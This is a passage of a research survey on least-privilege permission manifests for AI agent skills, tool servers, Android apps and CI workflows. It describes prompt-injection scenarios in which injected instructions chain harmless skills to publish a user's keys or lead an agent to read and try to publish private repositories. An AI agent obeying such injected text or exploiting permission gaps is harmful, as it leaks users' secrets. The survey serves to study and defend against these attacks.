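Neither agent can reach *f* alone, but together they can. Therefore, no procedure that checks each component separately and then combines them can guarantee that the combination is safe. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have long known the phenomenon. The proof doesn't show how often dangerous combinations occur.

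*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 agent skills from the public registry ClawHub, each of which had passed the study's scanner on its own. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because their combined abilities matched a dangerous pattern, such as reading files and sending data out. The scanner was deliberately oversensitive, and human reviewers upheld about 18% of a sample of 200 matches, after weighting for how common each pattern was. This suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs would be upheld, provided that a pair's different matches tend to be right or wrong together.

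Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, looked for paths by which data or instructions could pass between skills. In their illustration, a backup skill copies a user's login keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author, who assumed the folder would hold only diagnostic files, uploads recent files from it to a public site. An injected instruction to run the first skill and then the second publishes the keys, although neither skill is malicious. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, the researchers found two combinations they could exploit in a working attack.

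The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted abilities that an agent could combine, whereas Gandhi and colleagues required a traceable connection. Real users also don't install random pairs. Many dangerous combinations therefore seem possible, but far fewer seem to give an attacker a ready-made path.

An author could add a rule such as "never use these three together" to a manifest, but the software enforcing it would have to track what the agent did earlier. A plain list of allowed operations can prevent the combination only by leaving out one of the three permissions for the entire run.

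### One entry that covers almost everything

A reviewer can see what the agent can do from an entry such as `read_issue`, but not from an entry for `run_shell_command` or a code interpreter, because these execute whatever program the model writes during the run. In Xu's terms, such a grant has one element but an enormous footprint.

Wang and colleagues ran trials that show how little a short list of tools can restrict. The models had only two tools, a shell and a file reader. When a user directly asked for it, some of the models issued commands to download a program from the internet and run it. Others refused. Both tools were on the allowed list, so the outcome depended on the model's willingness. (The trials recorded the commands that the models issued, not whether the downloads worked.)

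Listing individual commands restricts an agent less than it appears to. Suppose a manifest for fixing a build lets the agent edit the project's files and run its tests, but doesn't give it a general shell. A test is a program, so the agent can write any code into a test and run it. Neither permission can be removed, because the agent has to edit the code and test the result to do the job.

User approvals can make this worse. Gandhi and colleagues note that once a user chooses "always allow" for a shell command, the agent can run it again without another prompt, even if the instruction comes from a newly installed skill.

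A better manifest for a general-purpose tool specifies what the tool can reach. For example, it could limit the shell to one folder and two network addresses, and a sandbox could enforce these limits whatever program the model writes. The manifest's author then has to know which files and addresses the work requires. For a build that downloads components from many sites, the list may again be long, and any listed site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen data.

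### Wrong purposes and unforeseen needs

Even a narrow permission can serve a purpose the owner never intended. Meta's email assistant may send messages to trusted recipients without approval because it needs to answer them. An injected instruction can't make it forward the inbox to a stranger, but it can make it send the user's friends a fraudulent request for money. The tool and the recipients are both on the list, but the message is harmful because of its content and because the user didn't want it sent.

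A list of operations and resources cannot represent this difference. If a legitimate message and a fraudulent one go to the same recipient through the same tool, the list has to allow both or block both. More detailed entries can separate some cases, as ScopeGate does with approved account numbers, but only where the list's author can specify the right values beforehand. Iyer and Babu state the same limit for their step-by-step method, which doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation or stop harmful values from being passed to an allowed tool.

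Open-ended tasks pose a further difficulty because the permissions they need depend on what the agent discovers. When a user asks an agent to fix a failing build, the cause might be a typo in one file, a changed setting on the test server, or a fault in a library in another repository. Each cause requires different permissions, so *N(t)* depends on the state of the project as well as the request.

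Whoever writes the manifest can either list only the most likely needs and accept that the agent will sometimes get stuck, or list everything that any plausible cause might require. The second list is again a union, this time over the possible courses of a single task. A more capable model could predict better, but it couldn't predict a fact it has to open the repository to learn.

### Elastic least privilege

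The fullest reply to these limits comes from Parkinson and colleagues, who propose that an agent's permissions expand and contract during the work. They call this elastic least privilege. A component outside the model, the issuer, hands out credentials and takes them back within three boundaries:

- The **baseline** is the small set of permissions that the agent always has.
- The **envelope** is the most it can get without a change of policy. The owner sets it in advance.
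- The **ceiling** forbids certain operations and combinations outright, whatever the agent is willing to pay. The organisation's security team sets it.

An agent receives access above the baseline as a lease, which ends when the time runs out, the agent returns it, or the agent's budget reaches zero. The maximum length of a lease depends on how powerful the access is. The example rates reading at 1, writing at 3 and administration at 9, and allows up to 60 minutes for a read lease and 20 for a write lease.

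Each kind of access carries labels for untrusted input, sensitive data, or an external or state-changing channel, and the ceiling applies Meta's rule that no session may have all three. A session keeps its labels after the access ends, because the model may still have the private text in its context. An agent therefore can't evade the rule by reading a secret, giving up the access and then publishing what it read.

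This is stricter than Meta's version, which would let an agent browse the internet, then permanently switch off outside communication and read internal data. Under Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, the label for the external channel would remain, so the issuer would refuse access to the internal data even though the agent could no longer send it anywhere. They acknowledge that persistent labels will block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the data first.

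#### What access costs

The agent pays for leased access by the minute:

*ρₜ = s(Πₜ) × Σ h_g w(x_g)*

Here *ρₜ* is the cost rate at time *t*, and the sum runs over every lease *g* the agent holds. *w(x_g)* is the power of the leased access, and *h_g* is a factor that starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. *Πₜ* is the set of labels the session has collected. The multiplier *s* grows as those labels approach a forbidden combination, and is 1.5 with one of the three labels and 3 with two. Since *s* applies to the whole sum, a request that adds a second label also raises the cost of existing leases.

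The agent sees these prices before it chooses a tool, including the price of keeping access it isn't using. In the build-fixing example, the session starts with one label because the agent reads public issues. It reads the code for six minutes, requests write access to the public repository, and returns everything six minutes later.

| Access held | Minutes | Units per minute | Total units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
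| Read | 6 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Read and write | 6 | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| **Step by step** | **12** | | **93** |
| **Read and write from the start** | **20** | **3 × (1 + 3) = 12** | **240** |

The factor of 1.22 is the surcharge for making a second request soon after the first. The step-by-step plan costs 93 units instead of 240, and the agent has write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

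Most of this saving comes from returning access early. If the agent requested everything at the start but returned it after 12 minutes, the same calculation would give 144 units. Returning access as soon as the work is done therefore saves 96 units, and reading before writing saves another 51.

Parkinson and colleagues chose these figures to illustrate the model, and they warn against reading the simulation as an empirical result. Nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. An agent might ignore them, or save units by abandoning the task.

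Some evidence suggests that requesting permissions one operation at a time needn't lead to an unnecessarily large set. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows, each with two to eight operations in a single Google service, using a program that always chose the narrowest sufficient permission for the next operation. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, the program finished with a minimal set of permissions for the whole workflow. But this result depends on Google's finely divided permissions, and Xu couldn't repeat the test on Microsoft's tables.

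#### What the budget guarantees

The budget also limits an agent that ignores the prices, including one that an attacker controls. Let *eₜ* be the total power of the access held above the baseline. Between times *t₀* and *t₁*:

*∫ eₜ dt ≤ b₀ + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ*

The left side is power multiplied by time, which Parkinson and colleagues call exposure. On the right, *b₀* is the starting budget, *r* is its refill rate, and *Δ* is any extra credit the owner approves. The bound holds because each unit of the agent's power uses at least one unit of budget per minute, and the budget can't go below zero.

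Their simulated attack shows how much this still allows. The budget starts at 600 units and refills by 5 a minute. An issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and from minute 92 the deceived agent requests one private repository every minute. The rising charge stops it at the ninth. The budget runs out shortly after minute 110, which ends the eight leases already granted. Over those 18 minutes the bound would allow 690 units of exposure, but the agent used about 116 because the multipliers charged its access at well above the minimum rate.

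The agent nevertheless read from eight private repositories. It failed to publish the code because the ceiling blocked a pull request that would have given the session all three labels, and did so again after the leases had ended. The budget reduced the amount of code at risk, but the rule against combining the three labels prevented the theft. Parkinson and colleagues say that the bound limits exposure, not harm, because an agent can disclose a secret within seconds. They recommend that the ceiling forbid irreversible actions or that each use require approval.

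The build-fixing session has a weakness that their ceiling doesn't cover. While the agent has write access, the session combines untrusted issues with the power to change a public repository, the combination Willison objected to. An injected instruction could get the agent to add malicious code during those six minutes without exceeding any limit. Under Ayzenberg's reading of Meta's rule, a repository that other people rely on would probably count as a sensitive system, so a person would have to supervise the session. Parkinson and colleagues' label covers only sensitive data. Extending it to important systems would close the gap, but the agent could no longer fix the build by itself after reading a public issue.

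#### What the scheme assumes

These guarantees hold only if the agent can act only through the issuer, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption. Like a gateway, the issuer cannot limit what the agent does with a broad token left within its reach. The issuer would then count only a small amount of authority while the agent had much more.

The labels also have to be correct. If somebody labels a web-fetching tool as having no external channel, the ceiling will permit the combination it was meant to forbid. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose labels and a program could check them against the tool's declared permissions and, where available, its source code.

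The envelope is still a list fixed in advance. In the example it allows reading and writing in all 50 repositories, so it is about as broad as the union that made the original token dangerous, but the agent doesn't hold all of that access at once and has to give back what it takes. The owner has to change the policy if the cause of the failing build is in a service outside the envelope, and has to approve extra credit if the agent needs more than the budget allows. In the simulated attack, the owner would have seen a single request for 22 private repositories during a simple issue summary, which should be easy to refuse. A deceived agent that asked for one relevant-looking repository would be much harder to catch.

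## Code analysis: over-requesting in phone apps, browser extensions and connected services

Even a careful author can't write one manifest that fits every task, and authors are often not careful. Researchers can measure part of the problem by comparing what a program declares with what its code does. Most of their evidence comes from Android, which has had permission manifests since 2008.

### Subtracting what the code uses

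An app's over-requested permissions are those in its manifest that its code cannot use, and its under-declared permissions are those its code can use but that are missing from the manifest. Anyone can read the manifest. To find the permissions the code can use, researchers need a map showing which permission, if any, each call to the operating system requires. They then search the compiled app for those calls and look each one up.

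Suppose an app for hikers declares `INTERNET`, `ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE`, `ACCESS_WIFI_STATE` and `CAMERA`. Its code makes three relevant calls:

| What the code does | Permission it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Downloads a trail map | `INTERNET` |
| Checks whether the phone is online | `ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE` |
| Opens the phone's own Camera app to take a picture | none |

Subtraction leaves `ACCESS_WIFI_STATE` and `CAMERA`. The hiking app doesn't need `CAMERA` because the phone's Camera app takes the picture with its own permission.

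The hard part is mapping each call to the permission it requires. In *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (2011), Felt, Greenwood and Wagner classified a small set of Android apps by hand, but they had to rely on Android's documentation, which gave the required permission for only 78 calls. Felt, Chin and colleagues then built a map by experiment in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, ran automatically generated tests on its calls, and repeated tests with and without the permission to confirm the results. They found 1,259 calls that check for a permission, and six errors among the 78 documented ones.

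Their tool, Stowaway, searches compiled apps for these calls. When it can't determine whether an app reads or changes some data, it assumes the app may do both. This makes *U* larger, so the tool tends to miss some over-requesting.

### Android apps

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps, most of them among the most popular in Android's store. They checked the results for 40 apps by hand and found that three of the 42 unneeded permissions it had reported were false alarms. In 105 of the other 900 apps, Stowaway couldn't identify some calls because the app assembled their names while running. It reported unneeded permissions in 32.7% of the remaining 795 apps. Allowing for false alarms lowers this to about 30%.

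Of the flagged apps, 56% had one unneeded permission and 94% had four or fewer. The most common unneeded permission let apps check the network connection, which is fairly harmless, but 6% of flagged apps had an unneeded camera permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege and sometimes failing.

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) reports less optimistic findings from 237 popular apps, followed through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times, and changes to Android itself explained fewer than 2% of these additions and removals. Stowaway classified 44.8% of the apps as over-privileged, with 25.2% over-privileged from the start and 19.6% becoming so as they added permissions. Another 11.6% started over-privileged but later stopped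 being so.

The 44.8% may be too high. Felt and colleagues built their map for Android 2.2, and the `NFC` permission, for short-range wireless communication, first appeared in Android 2.3. `NFC` was one of the five permissions that developers most often added when an app became over-privileged. If Wei and colleagues used the original map, Stowaway would have wrongly flagged apps that used `NFC`.

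Apps have continued to add permissions. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps from a collection spanning 2013 to 2025, and found that 17% had added a permission from a group, such as contacts or text messages, in which they had already requested one. Android approves these additions without asking the user again. The figure leaves out permissions from new groups, so it understates how often apps add permissions. It also doesn't show whether the apps' code uses the added permissions.

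Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, examined the code of 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each. They found at least one sign of poor data handling in 7,548 of them, or 76.4%. These signs include unneeded permission requests but also code that may send sensitive data over the network, so the figure isn't a rate of over-requesting and can't be compared with the one from 2011.

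A smaller study of shopping apps, *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025), did count unused permissions, and its results look much worse than those Felt and colleagues reported in 2011. The American apps declared about 20 permissions on average and used about seven. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a permission. Felt and colleagues excluded permissions that Google or app developers define outside the operating system, but some of the most common permissions in the shopping apps appear to belong to Google's notification and installation services. A map of Android's own calls has no entries for those permissions, so they could look unused even in an app that depends on them.

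The shopping apps also averaged nearly eight "ghost" permissions each, which the code tries to use but the manifest doesn't declare. These often come from third-party libraries. Android enforces its manifests, so calls that need these permissions should fail, and most are presumably in library code for features that the app doesn't offer.

### Browser extensions

Subtraction works less well for browser extensions, because their most important permissions specify websites. An extension can use the same code to read a page on any site, so the code may not show which sites the extension needs.

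Researchers can still count how many extensions request access to all websites. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) reports that 18 of 22 extensions for Firefox on Android did so, compared with about 4% of Chrome Apps, which are programs that run inside the Chrome browser. These counts are only weak evidence of over-requesting, because they include extensions that need such broad access, such as ad blockers, along with any that don't, such as one that finds discounts at a single shop.

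### GitHub workflows

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too much privilege. The study covered 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, with data up to July 2021. Developers can limit a workflow's access with a `permissions` field. Without that field, GitHub gave the workflow permission to read and change the repository. Only about 900 workflows had the field. Koishybayev and colleagues counted all the others as over-privileged, on the grounds that software for building and testing code rarely needs to change it. They did not compare the permissions each workflow had with the permissions it used.

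That reasoning is sound for most workflows but not all. The researchers found their repositories by searching for actions taken by the account that workflows use, so their sample favours repositories where workflows change things. Of the roughly 900 workflows with a `permissions` field, 38% had something other than read-only access. The true share with unneeded write access is therefore below 99.8%, but these data don't show how far below.

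The figure is better evidence about defaults. Hardly anyone writes a manifest when leaving it out gives the program full access. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default, a workflow couldn't change the repository if its author wrote nothing, and the author would have to ask for more access.

The share of workflows without any declared permissions has since fallen. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories and found that it went from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024, a period in which GitHub was promoting better practice. These figures don't measure over-requesting, because an author can declare too much, and a workflow without a declaration gets the repository's default permissions, which don't always include write access.

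Even a correct declaration can give some steps of a workflow more access than they need, because it applies to every step in a job. *Granite* (2025) describes a three-step job with permission to write to pull requests. One step, which uses the add-on `tj-actions/changed-files`, gets that permission without needing it. Attackers compromised this add-on in March 2025. Koishybayev and colleagues also found that every step could read all the passwords and keys that the workflow used, including those its author had passed to only one step. An agent with one manifest for all its tools has the same problem if any of those tools is malicious.

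### Applications connected to Microsoft 365

A connected application usually runs on its maker's servers, where outsiders can't search the code. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, therefore compared applications for Microsoft 365 with others of the same kind. These applications request OAuth scopes, some of which cover every mailbox, file or chat in an organisation.

Finding out which permissions the applications request was difficult. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 add-ins, but often without their permissions. Longo and colleagues combined data from several stores, from automated installations on a test account and from their own university's records, and obtained 1,069 applications with both a usable description and a list of permissions. An administrator who wants to compare two products before installing either faces the same obstacle.

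They sorted the applications into 24 topics by description, then used three algorithms to find those with unusual permissions for their topic. All three algorithms flagged 139 applications, or 13%. To explain a flag, the researchers scored each permission by its rarity. If a share *p* of the *N* applications in a topic request a permission, an application that requests it gets the score:

*S = −log p / log N*

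In a topic with 65 applications, a permission that only one of them requests scores 1, and a permission that half of them request scores about 0.17.

Some flagged requests are hard to justify. The project-management application monday.com asked for permission to change how every user in the organisation logs in. Officely, which books desks, could delete any chat message in the organisation. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand and judged the permissions excessive in six, but their descriptions clearly support that judgment for only four. One of the others, TeamOrgChart, seemed to request too few permissions for its stated purpose.

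The 13% is not an estimate of how many applications over-request, because two of the eight stood out for using narrow permissions that cover a single team or chat, which is good practice but rare. The method also can't detect excessive permissions that all similar applications share. For example, HubSpot and Applauz, described as notification tools, asked to read Teams conversations, but neither looked unusual because many other notification tools did the same.

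### Why developers ask for too much

Felt and colleagues traced many unneeded permissions to developers' confusion. Of the apps that requested `CAMERA` unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's Camera app, like the hiking app in the example. Of those with an unneeded `INTERNET` permission, 82% opened a web address in the phone's browser. Developers also confused permissions with similar names. Among apps with an unneeded Wi-Fi permission, 71% did need the similarly named network permission. One app had an unneeded permission that a prominent search result wrongly described as necessary.

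Better documentation should prevent many of these mistakes, possibly including those in AI-written code. Liao and Xing gave 30 Android programming tasks to three language models and the coding tool Cursor. Each produced between 46 and 59 instances of risky data handling, a category that includes unneeded permissions. When the researchers supplied 31 coding guidelines, the number fell to zero. They had written the guidelines for the kinds of situations the tasks covered, so the guidelines would probably work less well on unfamiliar problems.

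Other extra permissions remain because keeping them doesn't hurt the developer. Some apps still had a permission to fake the phone's location, which developers use in testing. Eight per cent of over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008, and 9% requested permissions that Android silently refuses to ordinary apps. Wei and colleagues found that 66% of the apps that manufacturers install on phones before sale were over-privileged, compared with 44.8% of the apps that users choose. This fits the idea that developers request more when nobody can refuse, since users don't approve pre-installed apps. However, manufacturers also add their own features to Android, and a map of the standard system might miss calls to those features and so count needed permissions as extra.

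Most over-privileged apps in 2011 had only one extra permission. Developers' fear that their apps would break better explains this than the lack of a penalty for over-requesting. A developer who is unsure about one permission will add that one, while developers who simply didn't care would presumably have requested many more. Felt and colleagues believe developers added permissions this way when the documentation was unclear, but they inferred it from the apps' code, which can't show whether a developer was cautious or mistaken.

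Developers may also request permissions for features they haven't built yet. In 2011, Android didn't automatically install updates that requested more permissions, which gave developers a reason to ask for everything in the first version. Felt and colleagues mention this incentive but don't measure how many developers responded to it. The 857 later additions that Wei and colleagues counted suggest that many developers either didn't plan ahead or didn't act on their plans.

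The remaining cause of over-requesting is a coarse permission vocabulary, which isn't the developer's fault. An internet radio app that connects to one address must request access to the whole internet if the platform has no smaller permission. The clearest evidence comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, because it covers the same developers requesting access for the same purpose on different platforms. The build services TravisCI and CircleCI requested read-only access to code on the hosting sites Bitbucket and GitLab, but on GitHub the only suitable scope gave full access to all of a user's public and private repositories.

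Google's finer permissions can still be broad. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes one operation, but Xu found that the two minimal permissions for it allow 73 and 148 operations. Android didn't seem to be moving towards finer permissions. Between 2009 and 2011 its permissions grew from 103 to 165, but Wei and colleagues found only one possible case of a broad permission being split into narrower ones.

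Narrower permissions also help only if developers use them. Microsoft offers more than 300 permissions, including some limited to single teams and chats, but few applications in Longo and colleagues' sample requested these narrow ones. The mind-mapping application Mindomo, for example, requested access to every file in the organisation to save its users' work, although Microsoft offers narrower file permissions.

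These causes need different remedies. Documentation and automatic checks can correct developers' confusion and remove leftover permissions, and a tool like Stowaway could warn developers before release. Only the platform can split a broad permission or change a default. So a publisher of agent tools who declares the smallest available scope may still give the agent far more access than its task needs.

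### What subtraction misses

Subtraction finds the permissions in the manifest that the code doesn't use (*M \ U*), but least privilege concerns those that the user's current task doesn't need (*M \ N(t)*). Because the code covers every task the app offers, and usually much else, an app can pass the subtraction test and still have far more access than the current task requires.

Some of the extra code never runs. If the hiking app still contained an old screen for sharing routes with contacts, and no button led to it, Stowaway would count `READ_CONTACTS` as used. Felt and colleagues didn't remove unreachable code, so their figures for over-requesting may be too low for this reason as well.

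Other code runs but doesn't serve the user. Wei and colleagues note that apps request `INTERNET` and `READ_PHONE_STATE`, which reveals details about the phone, partly because embedded advertising needs them. Subtraction counts these permissions as legitimate. To find such cases, researchers have to compare permissions with an app's purpose. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) did this for 50 apps and counted an app as over-permissioned if it requested more than one sensitive permission unrelated to its claimed function. This measure is closer to what users care about, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about what a function requires.

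Usage records are another way to measure over-requesting. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which the accounts and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Records show real behaviour, including which code runs, but they can make a permission look unnecessary just because nobody has needed it yet. For example, a program may go years without using its permission to restore a backup.

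Calls through other programs cause a different error. Felt and colleagues describe an app that asked Android's store app to install another app. Subtraction correctly shows that the first app doesn't need the installation permission, because the store app has it. But the first app can still cause an installation, so it has more authority than its manifest or code suggests.

All these gaps make programs look less privileged than they are. Calls the tool can't see have the opposite effect, because they make a permission the app needs look unused. Two of the three false alarms in the hand-checked sample came from apps that ran shell commands, and the third came from an app with an embedded web page that used the phone's location. Stowaway also flagged 53% of the apps whose calls it couldn't fully identify, compared with 33% of the rest. The problem is much worse for an agent with a shell, because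 nobody can find *U* beforehand for commands the model writes during the run.

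## Code analysis: what agent skills and tool servers declare and what they can do

Skills are harder to analyse than phone apps because they contain instructions in ordinary language, sometimes alongside code, and the agent decides which commands to run after reading them. Researchers therefore usually have a language model read a skill to determine what it can do, which makes their figures less certain than those for Android. They then have to compare the result with the skill's declaration, which is easy to misread.

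### The allowed-tools field

Every skill begins with a short header, in which the Agent Skills specification permits six fields. Only `allowed-tools` resembles a list of permissions. It is optional and experimental, and agents differ in how they support it. Willison (2025) pointed to this field when calling the specification "quite heavily under-specified".

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one of the products that support the `allowed-tools` field. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a skill's header contains `allowed-tools: Read`, the agent can read files without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. This permission ends when the user sends the next message, and the user's ordinary permission settings still govern every other tool.

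A longer list therefore means fewer permission prompts, and an empty list leaves the user's normal protection in place. This is nearly the reverse of a least-privilege manifest, where an empty list would leave the agent with no access. The skill's author writes the list, and Claude Code applies it even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access, and advises users to review the lists in a repository's skills before running Claude Code there.

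Claude Code also has a field that does restrict the agent, `disallowed-tools`. The agent can't use the tools listed there until the user's next message, but any tool the author forgets to list stays available. The field also isn't one of the six standard ones, and a skill that contains it can't be uploaded to Anthropic's claude.ai service. Organisations can exert stronger control with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills and apply the organisation's own rules.

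The standard header has no field for passwords, keys or environment variables (settings in the user's session, where programs often look for keys). A skill's author can mention such needs only in `compatibility`, a free-text field of up to 500 characters. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's library of 163 skills for researchers, 29 of which name an environment variable that looks like a credential.

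### Declarations on two marketplaces

In the summer of 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. They mostly chose moderately popular skills, reasoning that the best-known ones already get attention and nobody installs the least popular. A language model read every file in each package and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. Half the skills showed evidence of shell access, 35% of reading files, 31% of writing files, 31% of contacting the network and 13% of using credentials.

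The researchers could read the headers of 6,061 skills, but only 770 of these, about one in eight, listed any tools. For those 770, they compared the list with the inferred capabilities, using the five kinds of capability that a header can express. They left out credentials and environment variables, which would have made almost every list look incomplete.

| Result of the comparison | Skills | Share of the 770 |
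| --- | --- | --- |
| Header matches the package | 166 | 22% |
| Header only understates it | 300 | 39% |
| Header only overstates it | 147 | 19% |
| Header understates one capability and overstates another | 157 | 20% |

Of the headers, 457 (59%) understated what the package could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. The omissions were mostly shell and network access, and the overstatements were mostly file reading.

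An understated header can be the safer choice, so the 457 aren't necessarily failures. Suppose a skill formats a report and then runs a script to upload it. If the header lists only the file reader, a reviewer may underestimate the skill, but the agent will normally still ask before it runs the script. If the author adds the shell, the header becomes accurate and the agent no longer asks. An author who leaves out the shell so that the user gets asked has used the field as the specification intends. Pandey and colleagues point out that overstating is the error that changes what the session permits. Their 59% shows that `allowed-tools` is a poor guide to a skill's capabilities, which is a serious problem for reviewers, but it doesn't show that 59% of these authors made a mistake.

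The larger weakness is that a model inferred the capabilities. If it listed shell access for a skill only because the instructions mention a command that the agent would rarely need, an accurate header would seem to understate what the skill can do. The human checks in the study mostly concerned whether skills were malicious, so they are little help in estimating how often this happened. Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, employs most of the researchers, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

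Running the skills provides only a limited check. An agent ran all but three of them in a sandbox, usually once and without a control run of the same agent without the skill. In the smaller group that did have controls, the agent used a shell and read environment variables every time even without the skill. The study recorded shell use for 518 skills, far fewer than the half that seemed capable of it, partly because one run exercises few of a skill's possible actions. But the study also recorded 518 skills for reading environment variables, and a different model version analysed 518 skills, so these counts may reflect how the researchers ran one batch.

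Of the 770 skills with a declaration, 91 used at least one of the five comparable capabilities in the sandbox, and 54 of those used one that was not listed in their header. This supports the general finding, though it is again unclear whether the skill or the agent was responsible.

### Does enforcement determine the mistake?

Pandey and colleagues argue that authors over-request when a manifest is enforced, as on phones, and under-declare when it is advisory. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for under-declaring comes largely from one marketplace, ClawHub. There, 88% of the headers that declared anything understated what the package could do, against 31% on skillsmp. These percentages imply that ClawHub supplied about 340 of the 457 understated headers. On skillsmp, about 265 of the 382 declaring skills understated nothing. At most 166 of those can have matched their packages,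 since that is the total for both sites, so at least 99 must have overstated something. That is at least 26% of skillsmp's declaring skills, and the true share could well be higher than the 31% that understated something. The field is equally advisory on both marketplaces, so something else must explain the gap between them, and the study doesn't identify what.

Even when the field is advisory, authors still have a reason to list too many tools. Each tool in `allowed-tools` saves the user an approval prompt, so an author who wants the skill to run smoothly may list tools just in case, much as Android developers did with permissions.

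Enforcement doesn't always lead to over-requesting either. GitHub enforces the `permissions` field in workflows, yet in 2021 almost nobody filled it in, because a workflow without the field could change the repository anyway. Over-requesting seems to depend on what happens when an author leaves a permission out. An omission breaks an Android app, but it had no effect in those workflows, and in a skill it triggers a permission prompt at most. This explanation fits all three cases. If it is right, skill authors would start to over-request if a sandbox blocked whatever they left out.

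Nothing stops a tool on a tool server from doing more than its description says. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They had a language model check each tool twice, once for agreement between description and code and once for disagreement, and used another query to settle conflicting answers. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools.

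Some of these resemble under-declaration. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. But the most common problem was overclaiming, as when a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones. This shows that people writing unenforced text will say too much when they have something to gain, and a more impressive description may lead a model to choose the tool more often. Overclaiming doesn't refute the idea that advisory manifests lead to under-declaration, because it isn't a request for permission.

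### Excess depends on the request

Even a perfectly accurate header would describe the skill rather than the task the user wants done. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that reports on a code repository. The skill inspects recent changes, collects information from the computer (including environment files that may hold secret keys), and sends its report to an outside address.

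One user asks for an analysis that takes the computer's set-up into account and for the report to be synchronised with the configured address. This request justifies collecting the set-up information and sending the report. Another user asks only for a local summary of risky changes, so the same two actions are excessive. The skill's manifest has to permit both actions to serve the first user, so it also permits them for the second.

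Wu and colleagues turn this into a definition. An action *a* is excessive under a request *p* if it is of a sensitive kind and either the request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it:

*Excess(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p))*

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if, without it, the run keeps the core steps and effects that the request calls for and still achieves the user's goal:

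*Unnec(a, p) = CorePreserved(a, p) ∧ GoalMet(a, p)*

This is stricter than the 1975 principle, which allows whatever access the job needs. If a skill could finish an upload only by reading a password the user never offered, reading it would be necessary but still excessive. That strictness seems right for agents, whose users often don't know what a task will involve, but it also means that a terse request may authorise very little.

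To apply the definition, SkillScope works in four steps:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions, and a language model flags those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. A model writes user requests that should lead to each flagged action, with sample files where needed.
3. An agent runs the skill in a sandbox twice for each request, once as published and once with the flagged action removed or disabled.
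4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did the job.

The upload is unnecessary for the local summary, because removing it changes nothing the user wanted, but it stays for the first user, whose report would not be synchronised without it.

Removing one action at a time can miss actions that a skill needs. If a skill fetches the same data from two places, the task still succeeds when only one fetch is removed, so the test marks both as unnecessary even though the skill needs one of them.

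Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, SkillScope flagged 8,328 and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) went beyond what at least one request required. Written instructions were involved in 5,541 of these and scripts in 1,498, with some overlap, so a tool that searched only the code would miss most of these skills. The confirmed cases seem reliable, since the researchers checked 300 of them by hand and upheld about 94% after weighting. On a separate set of 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the others.

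SkillScope generated 16,743 requests specifically to reach suspicious actions, and 7,033 of them (42%) triggered an excessive action. Users' ordinary requests would presumably do so less often.

#### Rewriting the skills

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly identified in the hand-labelled set. When the excessive actions were deleted, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks could still be completed, because other users need those actions. SkillScope instead puts a condition on each action. For example, the agent may send the report only if the user asked it to. If the action is inside a script, a model first splits the script so that the agent can run the rest separately.

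With these conditions, all 249 tasks could still be completed, and the number of excessive actions fell by 88.56%, from 472 to 54, counting each action once per request that triggered it. Tests with four commercial coding agents gave similar reductions. This is a good result for a step that a marketplace could take before publishing a skill. However, SkillScope derives the conditions from requests it generates, and the researchers appear to have tested the repaired skills on those same requests, so results might be worse on unfamiliar ones.

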